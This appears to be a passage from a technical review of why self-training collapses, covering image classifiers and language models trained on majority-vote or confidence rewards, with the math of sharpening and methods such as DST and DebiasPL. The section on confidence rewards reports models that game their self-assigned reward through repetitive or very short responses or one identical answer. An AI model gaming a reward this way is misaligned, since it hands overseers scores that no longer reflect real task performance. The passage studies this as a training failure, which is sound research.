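A full reset undoes a collapse because it restores the originally deployed network. If accuracy returns on the same kind of images, the images alone didn't cause the failure. But the reset restores the features, the balance between classes and often the optimiser's internal state all at once, so it doesn't show which of them had gone wrong. It also doesn't show that the collapse was permanent, because it replaces the collapsed network without testing whether that network could recover by other means.

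The success of Lim and colleagues' partial resets suggests that the layers near the output often cause the most damage. This is weak evidence about models that have already collapsed, because the method is meant to be applied before collapse.

In Lim and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs, ETA updated only scales and shifts, which make up about 53,000 of the network's 25.5 million weights. The image filters and the final classification layer kept their pre-trained values, yet accuracy on the hard streams fell almost to chance. A pre-trained network can therefore collapse with more than 99% of its weights unchanged. Its features may still become useless, because a scale near zero removes most of a filter's output, however good the filter is.

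Sójka and colleagues measured the features' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary across a fixed set of 150 images. In four of six collapses on the repeated streams, it fell substantially, in some cases by half, and in the other two it fell slightly. Frozen teachers kept it higher. This drop would be expected if lost features caused the collapse, but a network that gives the same answer to nearly every image might also lose varied features as a result. Sójka and colleagues report that the two occur together but do not report which comes first.

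## Do language models collapse when they train on their own answers?

Language models can collapse in much the same way as Tent's classifiers. They often improve for a few hundred steps of training on their own answers, then lose most of their accuracy if training continues on a large set of problems. All the language models in these experiments were pre-trained, because a network with random weights would have no sensible answers to learn from. The experiments therefore don't compare pre-trained models with models trained from scratch.

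### How a majority vote becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A majority-vote reward needs no known solution. The model answers the same problem several times, and its most common final answer, called the pseudo-label, is used in place of the known solution.

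Suppose the model gives $n$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to a problem, and $\hat{a}$ is the most common one. The reward $r_j$ and the advantage $A_j$ of answer $j$ are

$$r_j = \mathbb{1}(y_j = \hat{a}), \qquad A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. For example, suppose the model answers "12" five times, "15" twice and "9" once. The average reward is 0.625, so each "12" has an advantage of 0.375 and each of the other answers has −0.625. If the correct answer is 15, this update makes the model less likely to give it.

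The method can still help because a vote among a model's answers is often more accurate than a single answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, its most common answer will nearly always be right. Training on those winning answers teaches the model to give the right answer more consistently.

When all the answers to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects training, whether the agreed answer is right or wrong.

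### From early gains to one answer for everything

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* called this method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) and applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Each training step used 16 problems and 32 answers per problem. The training problems came from DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, and the test problems from three other sets.

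When the model trained on its own answers, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting model's accuracy, and then fell sharply, while a run with true answers kept improving.

The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Its votes were therefore almost unanimous and earned nearly the maximum reward.

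At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or roughly half the training set. The model had probably not seen any problem twice by then, so repeated training on the same wrong labels is unlikely to have caused the fall. What it learned from some problems must have changed its answers to others.

The feedback between the model and its labels was probably the cause, since training stayed stable in the earlier comparison, which used the starting model's votes as fixed labels.

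The difficulty of the problems also affected whether and when the model collapsed. On MATH, a set of 12,000 easier problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps. On the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, the model completed three passes without collapsing. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without further training on reasoning tasks, also collapsed on the full DAPO set but not on its easiest third.

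This kind of collapse could last even without catastrophic forgetting. Once all 32 answers to every problem agree, almost nothing changes the model except the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SRT gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001.

### How each update strengthens the leading answer

He et al. derive how far one round of majority-vote training could move a model. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for changing the model, which is the KL divergence weighted by $\beta$.

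Let $p$ be the current probability of the most common answer and $q$ its probability after the update. The answers within each group, majority and non-majority, keep their relative probabilities, so the quantity to maximise is

$$q - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

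The update therefore adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of the most common answer. Solving for the new probability, now written $p'$, gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.97 after four. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it describes both a useful improvement and a mistake becoming permanent.

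This is an upper limit, because a real training step covers only part of the distance. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained on a single problem with 1,024 answers per step. The most common answer's share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10, 91.1% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. Results were similar on three other problems, and the most common answer did not change during training on any of the four.

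The calculation also measures each change from the current model. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model and $\beta$ were 1, the probability would settle at 0.64 instead of approaching 1. But penalties are usually much weaker in practice. By the same formula, SRT's weight of 0.001 would allow the log-odds to rise by 1,000. He and colleagues tried a weight of 0.005, which delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

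He and colleagues tested this sharpening on 25 separate problems, rewarding the model for confidence in its whole response instead of using a vote. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's most likely answer had switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training mainly made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

### Five rewards with different failures

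He and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pre-trained model with 1.7 billion weights, using the DAPO problems. They compared majority voting with four rewards that measure the model's confidence directly.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Accuracy declined gradually |
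| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word piece | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen word pieces | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High probability of the whole response | Very short responses |

The formulas explain the last three failures. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or word pieces. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, so the model can easily raise the reward by shortening its response. The two entropy-based rewards are averaged over the response, so the model can raise them by adding predictable repetition.

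He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the KL penalty and the size of the mini-batches, the groups into which they split each batch for updates. Most settings affected only how soon the model collapsed. With a mini-batch size of 1, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps, probably because the model kept changing while it trained on rewards for older answers. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

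They conclude that all such rewards eventually fail, but self-certainty is a partial exception in their results. It stayed stable with every number of answers per problem they tried, though it didn't improve much, and adding a KL penalty also seemed to prevent its collapse. Those runs lasted only one pass through the data, so they could have collapsed later.

### The effect of the starting model

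How soon a model collapses depends strongly on its earlier training. He and colleagues compared base models, which have only general pre-training, with versions also trained on written examples of good responses. They tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of answers for which the vote gives the same reward as the true solution would. If all of a model's answers to each problem are the same wrong answer, its reward accuracy is zero.

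For Qwen2.5-1.5B, reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model from the same family with further training on reasoning, stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a version trained on further examples improved before it collapsed.

Instruction tuning does not always protect a model from collapse. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the maximum self-assigned reward by about step 180, as did the base model. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned version lasted longest but still collapsed. More parameters didn't help either, since Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

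Good earlier training may help by making a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct. In experiments by He and colleagues, models that lasted longer before reward accuracy fell below 1% also tended to gain more from training with true answers. Under settings chosen to cause a quick collapse, all seven models, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, fell below that level after between 14 and 195 steps. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

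### Why small sets of problems were safer

He and colleagues next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems were stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

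Because the number of steps was fixed, the model saw each problem about 600 times in the set of 32, 150 times in the set of 128 and 38 times in the set of 512. More repetition therefore went with less collapse. The model's answers to the 32 problems quickly came to agree with each other, and after that the model had little more to learn from voting on them.

In a similar case from the SRT experiments, the model trained directly on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. Its answers to nearly every problem became unanimous, but its accuracy remained high. On a small set of problems, the model can settle on a different answer for each one and then stop changing.

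He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is consistent with their explanation, but a collapse would also increase the divergence.

The number of training problems alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the easiest 5,800 DAPO problems without collapsing, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base failed with 512 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also remained stable for ten passes over 919 older competition problems. Because the models and settings differed, the change between 128 and 512 problems is best treated as specific to one model and one training set.

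### A shared direction that grows with the number of problems

Sharpening explains why a model becomes certain of one answer per problem, but not why it gives the same answer to every problem. The model would earn just as much reward if it settled on a different answer for each problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the answers converge because the model uses the same weights for every problem, and a change that moves all the answers together can grow faster than the model settles on individual answers.

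Ding's simplest model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, with a strength set by the coupling $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could represent a general preference for a particular number or answer format.

When the model gives three answers to each problem, majority-vote training changes the log-odds on average in proportion to

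$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of plus. $F$ is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is, so it strengthens whichever is ahead. Across all the problems, the log-odds follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ counts updates, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. The first term sharpens one problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows because training returns to each problem less often. The second term comes from the shared weight $v$, which every problem updates, so it doesn't shrink.

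Suppose half the problems favour plus and half favour minus, all with log-odds of size $a$. Their effects on $v$ cancel. Now let random variation in the sampled answers shift every problem slightly towards plus, by $w$. The average becomes

$$\langle F\rangle = \frac{F(a+w)-F(a-w)}{2} \approx F'(a)\,w$$

The shift grows while $F'(a)$ is positive, which is true when $a$ is below $\ln(2+\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.32$, or equivalently when the preferred answers have probabilities below 0.79. Above that, the shift shrinks.

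Sharpening gradually raises $a$ past this limit and ends the growth. With more problems it takes longer, so the shared shift has more time to grow. Dividing the growth rate of $w$ by the rate at which $a$ increases gives

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Integrating from the initial confidence $a_0$ to the limit gives the total growth in $\ln w$:

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a_0)}$$

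where $F^* = 1/(6\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.0962$ is the largest value of $F$. In Ding's simulations, the problems usually collapsed to one answer when $\Lambda$ exceeded about 2.6. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a_0)]}$$

For an initial confidence of 0.5, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.62, $F(a_0)$ is about 0.0576, and the logarithm is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical size is $2.6/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 506 problems. A small shared shift would grow about 14-fold with 512 problems but only double with 128.

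The critical size is close to He and colleagues' 512 problems, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because the coupling of 0.1 is an illustrative value that doesn't come from a language model. A coupling of 0.2 would give a critical size of 126, and 0.05 would give about 2,000.

The initial confidence has an even larger effect. The table keeps the coupling at 0.1 and compares the formula with Ding's simulations.

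| Initial log-odds of the preferred answer | Probability | Critical size from the formula | Critical size in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 158 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 506 | 536 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | about 10,100 | 8,740 |
| 1.4 or more | 0.80 or more | none | no collapse with up to 16,384 problems |

This could explain why SRT was stable on the easiest third of DAPO despite the large number of problems, since the model's answers to many of those problems already agreed strongly with each other. It also fits the early collapse of base models, whose answers usually varied more at the start.

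The findings on the number of answers per problem are harder to reconcile. In Ding's simulations, increasing the number from 3 to 16 raised the critical size from 548 to 1,557 problems, so larger votes should make collapse less likely. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 220 steps with 16 answers per problem and within 180 with 32, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. The two results measure different things, and larger votes could both speed up training and raise the critical size, but the Qwen result doesn't support Ding's prediction.

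### Removing the shared direction from a small network

Ding tested the explanation more directly on a small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network started from random weights and trained on true labels for 10 to 120 steps, then only on its own majority votes. Of 924 runs, 71% collapsed, so a network doesn't need broad pre-training to collapse in this way.

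One version of the network processed the two halves in both orders and subtracted the reverse-order output from the original-order output. Any change that raised both outputs equally cancelled out, which removed the shared direction, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding put back a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in a small network with two possible answers.

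The theory was much worse at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. Ding measured the coupling in each initial network and used it to simulate training. The simulations were right about the usual outcome in 71% of the tested combinations of network, settings and training-set size, but predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. For one network, the formula gave essentially no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed. The coupling changes as a network learns, which could explain some of the errors.

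A shared direction also doesn't have to favour the same answer for every input. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common. The network then stopped giving one answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly. Checking only whether the answers remain varied could therefore miss a collapse.

Ding did not test pre-trained language models, so it remains an open question whether the same mechanism explains the SRT collapse. The theory would, however, predict the model's identical answers.

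### Can wrong votes still improve a model?

When a model trains on the majority vote among its own answers, a wrong vote usually strengthens the mistake on that problem but may have little effect on the model as a whole. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 problems per step, with 16 answers to each. At the start, the majority vote was right on only 34% of the problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model's single-answer accuracy on 500 test problems had risen by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points it gained when trained on the true answers.

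Their explanation depends on whether the errors push the model in a common direction. If $B$ gradients have length $s$ and an average pairwise alignment of $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\Big\rVert^2 = B s^2\big[1+(B-1)\rho\big]$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from problem $i$. With no alignment, the length of the sum grows with the square root of $B$. With some alignment, it eventually grows in proportion to $B$.

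Suppose 160 problems each have a correct gradient of length 1, and these gradients have an average alignment of 0.02 with each other. Their sum has a length of about 26. If 80 of the problems also have errors of length 1 in unrelated directions, those errors sum to a length of about 9. If the errors had an average alignment of 0.04, their sum would have a length of about 18 and would disturb the update much more.

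Wilson and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct gradients were about 30 to 60 times as aligned as the voting errors. On that model and four others from the Qwen and Llama families, they compared the average majority-vote update with the average update from true answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they estimated the cosine of the angle between the two updates at between 0.997 and 1.013. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, and the estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

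They also deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Reversing 20% based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing about 31% that way made it negative. This is good evidence that errors with a common pattern do far more damage than the same number of unrelated errors.

Experiments by He and colleagues support the idea that wrong votes can help. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. After 100 steps, every vote on those problems was wrong, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. However, a model can score higher by learning how to present its answer, without learning to solve more problems. In Wilson and colleagues' run with true answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.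 Earlier research that they cite found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of these gains may not depend on the votes.

The finding about wrong votes doesn't show that long training is safe. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas SRT peaked after at least 400, though with fewer problems per step. The model's outputs also became much more random after step 15 of the majority-vote run, and they did not analyse this change. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with training on true answers. So updates that look almost equivalent at each step can lead to different results.

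The errors were also slightly related from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct gradients. Their sum grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. This small common error might be the start of the shared shift in Ding's theory, but confirming that would require following the errors until a model collapses.

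Wilson and colleagues' results also complicate the case for fixed labels. At step 20, they relabelled the model's answers using votes from the starting model. These votes were nearly as accurate as the current ones (33% correct compared with 35%), but they supplied only 63% of the update in the correct direction, while current votes supplied 98%. Fixed labels may therefore improve the model less at each step, although they break the feedback loop. SRT reached similar accuracy with both kinds of label, which suggests that this loss can be small over a full run.

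There is less evidence about majority voting itself outside mathematics. Wilson and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues' work on programming problems as another case in which a model trained on its own rewards improved early and then collapsed. Guo and colleagues' models also collapsed on chemistry and biology questions, but those models learned from a copied teacher that was sometimes given successful answers. These cases suggest that the risk extends beyond mathematics, but they don't show that a shared direction caused each failure.

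## Which changes to pseudo-labelling prevent collapse?

Setting the pseudo-labels before training and keeping them fixed breaks the feedback loop, but it also prevents the labels from improving with the model. Other methods keep relabelling and try to limit the damage from wrong labels. Debiased Self-Training (DST), which Chen and colleagues proposed to remedy FixMatch's failures, is one of the few tested both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning a pre-trained model.

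### One head makes the labels, another learns from them

In FixMatch, the same head makes the pseudo-labels and learns from them. DST gives these jobs to two heads on one backbone. The main head $h$ makes the pseudo-labels and learns only from true labels. The second head, $h_{\text{pseudo}}$, learns only from the pseudo-labels. With $\psi$ for the backbone and $\hat f_{\psi,h}$ for the pseudo-labels that pass the threshold, the loss is

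$$\min_{\psi,\,h,\,h_{\text{pseudo}}}\; L_L(\psi, h) + \lambda\, L_U(\psi, h_{\text{pseudo}}, \hat f_{\psi,h})$$

$L_L$ is the cross-entropy on labelled images, and $L_U$ is the cross-entropy on strongly altered unlabelled images. If the main head labels a dog as a cat, the wrong label is used to train the second head but doesn't update the main head's own weights. After training, only the main head is needed to make predictions.

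An exponential moving average (EMA) teacher doesn't separate generating pseudo-labels from training on them, because its head is an average of student heads that were all trained on pseudo-labels.

### Training against the worst possible head

Separate heads do nothing about the errors present before self-training, which Chen and colleagues call data bias. With four labelled images per class, many different boundaries fit the labelled images perfectly and disagree about the rest. DST therefore trains a third head, $h'$, to be the worst of them, and trains the backbone to make even that head agree with the pseudo-labels:

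$$\min_{\psi,\,h,\,h_{\text{pseudo}}}\;\max_{h'}\;\; L_L(\psi,h) + L_U(\psi,h_{\text{pseudo}},\hat f_{\psi,h}) + \big[L_U(\psi,h',\hat f_{\psi,h}) - L_L(\psi,h')\big]$$

- $L_L(\psi,h)$ teaches the backbone and main head to classify the labelled images correctly.
- $L_U(\psi,h_{\text{pseudo}},\hat f_{\psi,h})$ teaches the backbone and second head to reproduce the pseudo-labels.
- $L_U(\psi,h',\hat f_{\psi,h})$ is the worst head's disagreement with the pseudo-labels. That head raises it, and the backbone lowers it.
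- $-L_L(\psi,h')$ penalises the worst head for getting labelled images wrong, so it can't simply disagree about everything. The backbone pushes this term the other way, making it harder for any head to fit the labelled images and still reject the pseudo-labels.

Suppose the features are single numbers, with a labelled cat at −1, a labelled dog at +1 and an unlabelled image at 0.2 that the main head classifies as a dog. Any boundary between −1 and +1 fits both labels, so the worst head can put its boundary at 0.5 and classify the image as a cat. If the backbone moves the image to 0.9, only boundaries between 0.9 and +1 fit both labels and still classify the image as a cat.

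### What each part added

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, starting from pre-trained networks.

| Version | Supervised pre-training | Self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| Two heads that label images for each other | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Separate heads, linear second head | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Separate heads, nonlinear second head | 60.6% | 60.9% |
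| The same, with the worst-case term | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Training one head without pseudo-labels matters much more than having two heads. A more flexible head doesn't explain the gain either, since plain FixMatch with a nonlinear head scored 54.1% and 50.4%.

The worst-case term made the largest difference. With supervised pre-training, the accuracy of the full method's pseudo-labels dipped early, then recovered and stayed above 70%, whereas the accuracy of FixMatch's kept falling. The worst-case term raised average accuracy on the 20 worst classes from 28.5% to 34.5%, but on the 10 worst, accuracy was 21.0% without it and 19.7% with it.

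In training from scratch, DST raised FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.6% to 56.1%, and accuracy rose steadily during training instead of fluctuating. DST also raised FlexMatch's accuracy from 59.5% to 65.4% and greatly reduced its late decline, but didn't eliminate it. A million steps with DST took 111 hours on four graphics cards, about 7% longer than the 104 hours for FixMatch.

Chen and colleagues also ran DST on the three pre-trained tasks where FixMatch had failed, and DST's accuracy stayed stable. Its default threshold was 0.7, the setting at which FixMatch failed completely on Food-101, so its stability there didn't come from stricter filtering. This evidence is only three curves, but DST also raised FixMatch's average final score over the eleven tasks, from 59.3% to 71.1% with supervised pre-training and from 55.6% to 68.7% with self-supervised pre-training.

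### Wrong labels still reach the backbone

DST protects the main head's weights but not the features that head uses, because the second head and the worst-case term both pass gradients from the pseudo-labels into the shared backbone. If an accepted label is wrong, the backbone changes to fit it, and the main head makes its next labels from the altered features. The worst-case term can also strengthen a mistake, because it measures disagreement with the pseudo-labels rather than the true labels. If the image at 0.2 were really a cat, moving it to 0.9 would make the error harder to undo.

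DST weakens the feedback loop but doesn't break it. Its main head keeps refitting the true labels, which probably explains why DST tolerates up to 30% wrong pseudo-labels. This refitting can work only while the features still separate the classes.

*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice about what to share. It freezes the pre-trained backbone and adds three small trainable modules that feed one classification head. The modules learn from pseudo-labels of high, medium and low confidence respectively. Only the high-confidence module also learns from true labels, and it makes the final predictions. The medium-confidence module learns to match predicted probabilities, and the low-confidence module learns to avoid the pseudo-label's class. Doubtful labels can still affect predictions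 through the shared head, and confident mistakes directly train the high-confidence module.

There is also some evidence that training the student can make the teacher's labels less reliable. *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (2026) tested FreeMatch, a method similar to FixMatch that adjusts its thresholds to the model's confidence. With stronger image alterations, the teacher's pseudo-labels became less reliable and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 76.7%.

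### Lower thresholds for weak classes

FlexMatch leaves the network alone and changes which labels it accepts. Zhang and colleagues count the confident predictions for each class $c$ and compare that count with the largest one:

$$\sigma_t(c) = \sum_{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\max p_n > \tau\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(\arg\max p_n = c\big), \qquad \beta_t(c) = \frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma_t(c')}$$

Here $p_n$ is the prediction for unlabelled image $n$ and $\tau$ is the usual threshold. The threshold for class $c$ is then

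$$T_t(c) = \frac{\beta_t(c)}{2-\beta_t(c)}\;\tau$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the class with the most confident predictions keeps a threshold of 0.95. A class with half as many has $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.32. The weak class therefore receives more pseudo-labels, and if enough of them are right, it catches up and its threshold rises.

Early in training, when most images have no confident prediction, FlexMatch divides by the number of unused images instead of the largest count. This warm-up makes all the thresholds start near zero and rise together. Chen and colleagues found that switching it off worked better for pre-trained networks.

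### Subtracting the imbalance from the scores

DebiasPL, the method that Wang and colleagues developed after finding CLIP's skewed predictions, keeps one threshold and corrects the scores. It tracks a running average $\hat p$ of the predicted probabilities and subtracts its logarithm before choosing a pseudo-label:

$$\tilde f_i = f(\alpha(x_i)) - \lambda \ln \hat p, \qquad \hat p^{\,\text{new}} = m\,\hat p^{\,\text{old}} + (1-m)\,\bar p$$

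Here $f(\alpha(x_i))$ are the network's scores for the weakly altered image, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\bar p$ is the mean prediction over the current unlabelled batch. The momentum $m$ works as it does in an EMA teacher. In the earlier two-class example, the network had learned to treat A as three times as common as B, which added $\ln 3$ to the log-odds of A. If $\hat p$ is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, a correction with $\lambda = 1$ subtracts that $\ln 3$. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, which would subtract half as much.

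They also change the loss for the strongly altered copy by adding $\lambda \ln \hat p_k$ to the score $z_k$ of each class before computing the cross-entropy. During training, this lowers the scores of rarely predicted classes the most, so the network has to learn higher raw scores for them.

In training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the score correction alone raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and adding the changed loss raised it to 94.6%. The spread in accuracy across five sets of labelled images fell from 3.5 points to 1.3, so the result depended less on which images had labels. FixMatch's pseudo-labels stayed unbalanced throughout training, while DebiasPL's became nearly even by the end.

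DebiasPL also helped a ResNet-50 pre-trained with MoCo v2. With 0.2% of the ImageNet labels, it reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for FixMatch with an EMAN teacher. In another test, CLIP's confident predictions replaced all human labels. Ordinary FixMatch reached 55.7%, below the 59.6% that CLIP scored without further training, whereas DebiasPL reached 68.3%. This is strong evidence that class imbalance can make self-training lower accuracy instead of raising it.

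The next table compares the methods when each class has four labels. The figures come from Chen and colleagues, except DebiasPL's score for training from scratch, which comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, supervised pre-training | Eleven tasks, supervised pre-training | Eleven tasks, self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
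| FixMatch | 87.2% | 50.6% | 53.1% | 59.3% | 55.6% |
| FlexMatch | 94.7% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| DebiasPL | 94.6% | not reported | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| DST with FixMatch | 89.3% | 56.1% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| DST with FlexMatch | 95.0% | 65.4% | 71.2% | 72.2% | 69.7% |

FlexMatch beat DST with FixMatch on both datasets when training from scratch, but was clearly behind it after pre-training. This may be because a network trained from scratch lacks confident labels for its weak classes, while a pre-trained one quickly becomes confident and needs more protection from wrong labels. Combining DST with FlexMatch gave the highest score in every column.

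### When the classes aren't balanced

FlexMatch treats a low count of confident predictions as a sign that the network has learned a class badly, which is wrong if the class is simply rare. A class with half as many images as the most common one can never have $\beta$ much above 0.5, even when the network classifies it perfectly, so its threshold stays near 0.32 and keeps admitting doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues explain FlexMatch's poor results on SVHN this way, because some digits are much more common than others in that dataset. In Chen and colleagues' runs from scratch, FixMatch scored 96.5% on SVHN and FlexMatch scored 89.6%.

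DebiasPL doesn't require the true class shares, but its correction still favours the classes the network predicts least. Suppose 75% of the images are A, the rest are B, and the network's probabilities are accurate. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.95, an image needs an original probability of 0.97 to be labelled A but only 0.92 to be labelled B. The correction therefore lets in more wrong B labels, even though the network's skew towards A matches the data.

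This can still help if the network exaggerates the skew or if the test gives every class equal weight. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, DebiasPL raised accuracy from 67.3% to 79.2% with 10% of the labels. The usual test set for this task is balanced, so accuracy on rare classes counts for more in the score than it would on an unbalanced stream of real images.

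An older correction, distribution alignment, adjusts predictions to match the class shares in the labelled set. This can do harm when the unlabelled images have different shares. DebiasPL doesn't assume that the shares match, and it improved FixMatch from 72.1% to 83.5% when the labelled images were very unbalanced but the unlabelled ones were balanced.

None of these corrections helps with images that belong to no known class. *FedBARE* (2026) reports runs of SemiFL, a federated self-training method, on CIFAR-10 with six known classes. When the unlabelled images included other classes, some runs collapsed to chance accuracy while nearly every image passed the confidence threshold. A matched run with only known classes didn't collapse.

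Balanced predictions alone don't prove that a correction has worked, as Ding's small network showed.

### Overconfident pre-trained teachers

Lowering the confidence threshold helps only if the extra labels are mostly right. *CW-BASS v2* examined this using DINOv2, a large image network pre-trained without labels, as both teacher and student. Training started from 183 photographs labelled at every pixel. After training, 98% of the teacher's pixel predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95, and the other 2% contained a disproportionate share of its errors. A fixed threshold of 0.95 let through 63% of the errors, whereas an adaptive threshold that settled near 0.33 let through 99.9%.

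Accuracy here is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best scores are means over three seeds, and the last two columns report results from one seed.

| Threshold rule | Best score | Epoch of best score | Fall by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 86.2 | 42 | 1.1 |
| One adaptive threshold | 84.4 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Separate adaptive threshold per class | 83.8 | 4 | 6.1 |
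| Adaptive threshold with a minimum that rises with confidence | 81.9 | 4 | 2.2 |

The class-specific rule peaked early and then lost more than six points, even though the scores come from an EMA teacher. But runs with the single adaptive threshold lost slightly less than those with the fixed one, so adaptive thresholds weren't always less stable. The fixed threshold's lead over the single adaptive one could be chance ($p = 0.22$), and the fixed-threshold runs used a somewhat different loss function.

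The proposed solution is to check the teacher on labelled images that neither it nor the student has trained on. If at least 95% of its confident predictions are correct, training uses the fixed threshold. Otherwise, it uses the adaptive threshold with the rising minimum. The share was about 98% on two datasets and 89% on ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes. On ADE20K, the adaptive threshold scored 50.6 and the fixed one 49.1, with one seed. On the training images, the same ADE20K teacher appeared 98.4% correct, which would have led to the wrong choice. The check picked the better threshold for all six teachers tested, but those teachers had already finished training, so the check hasn't yet been used to guide a run from the start.

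*CoVar* (2026) also tracks selection during training. Its method selects labels using both the highest probability and how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. With a fixed threshold, the accepted labels became less accurate as more passed, while CoVar accepted more labels and kept their accuracy stable.

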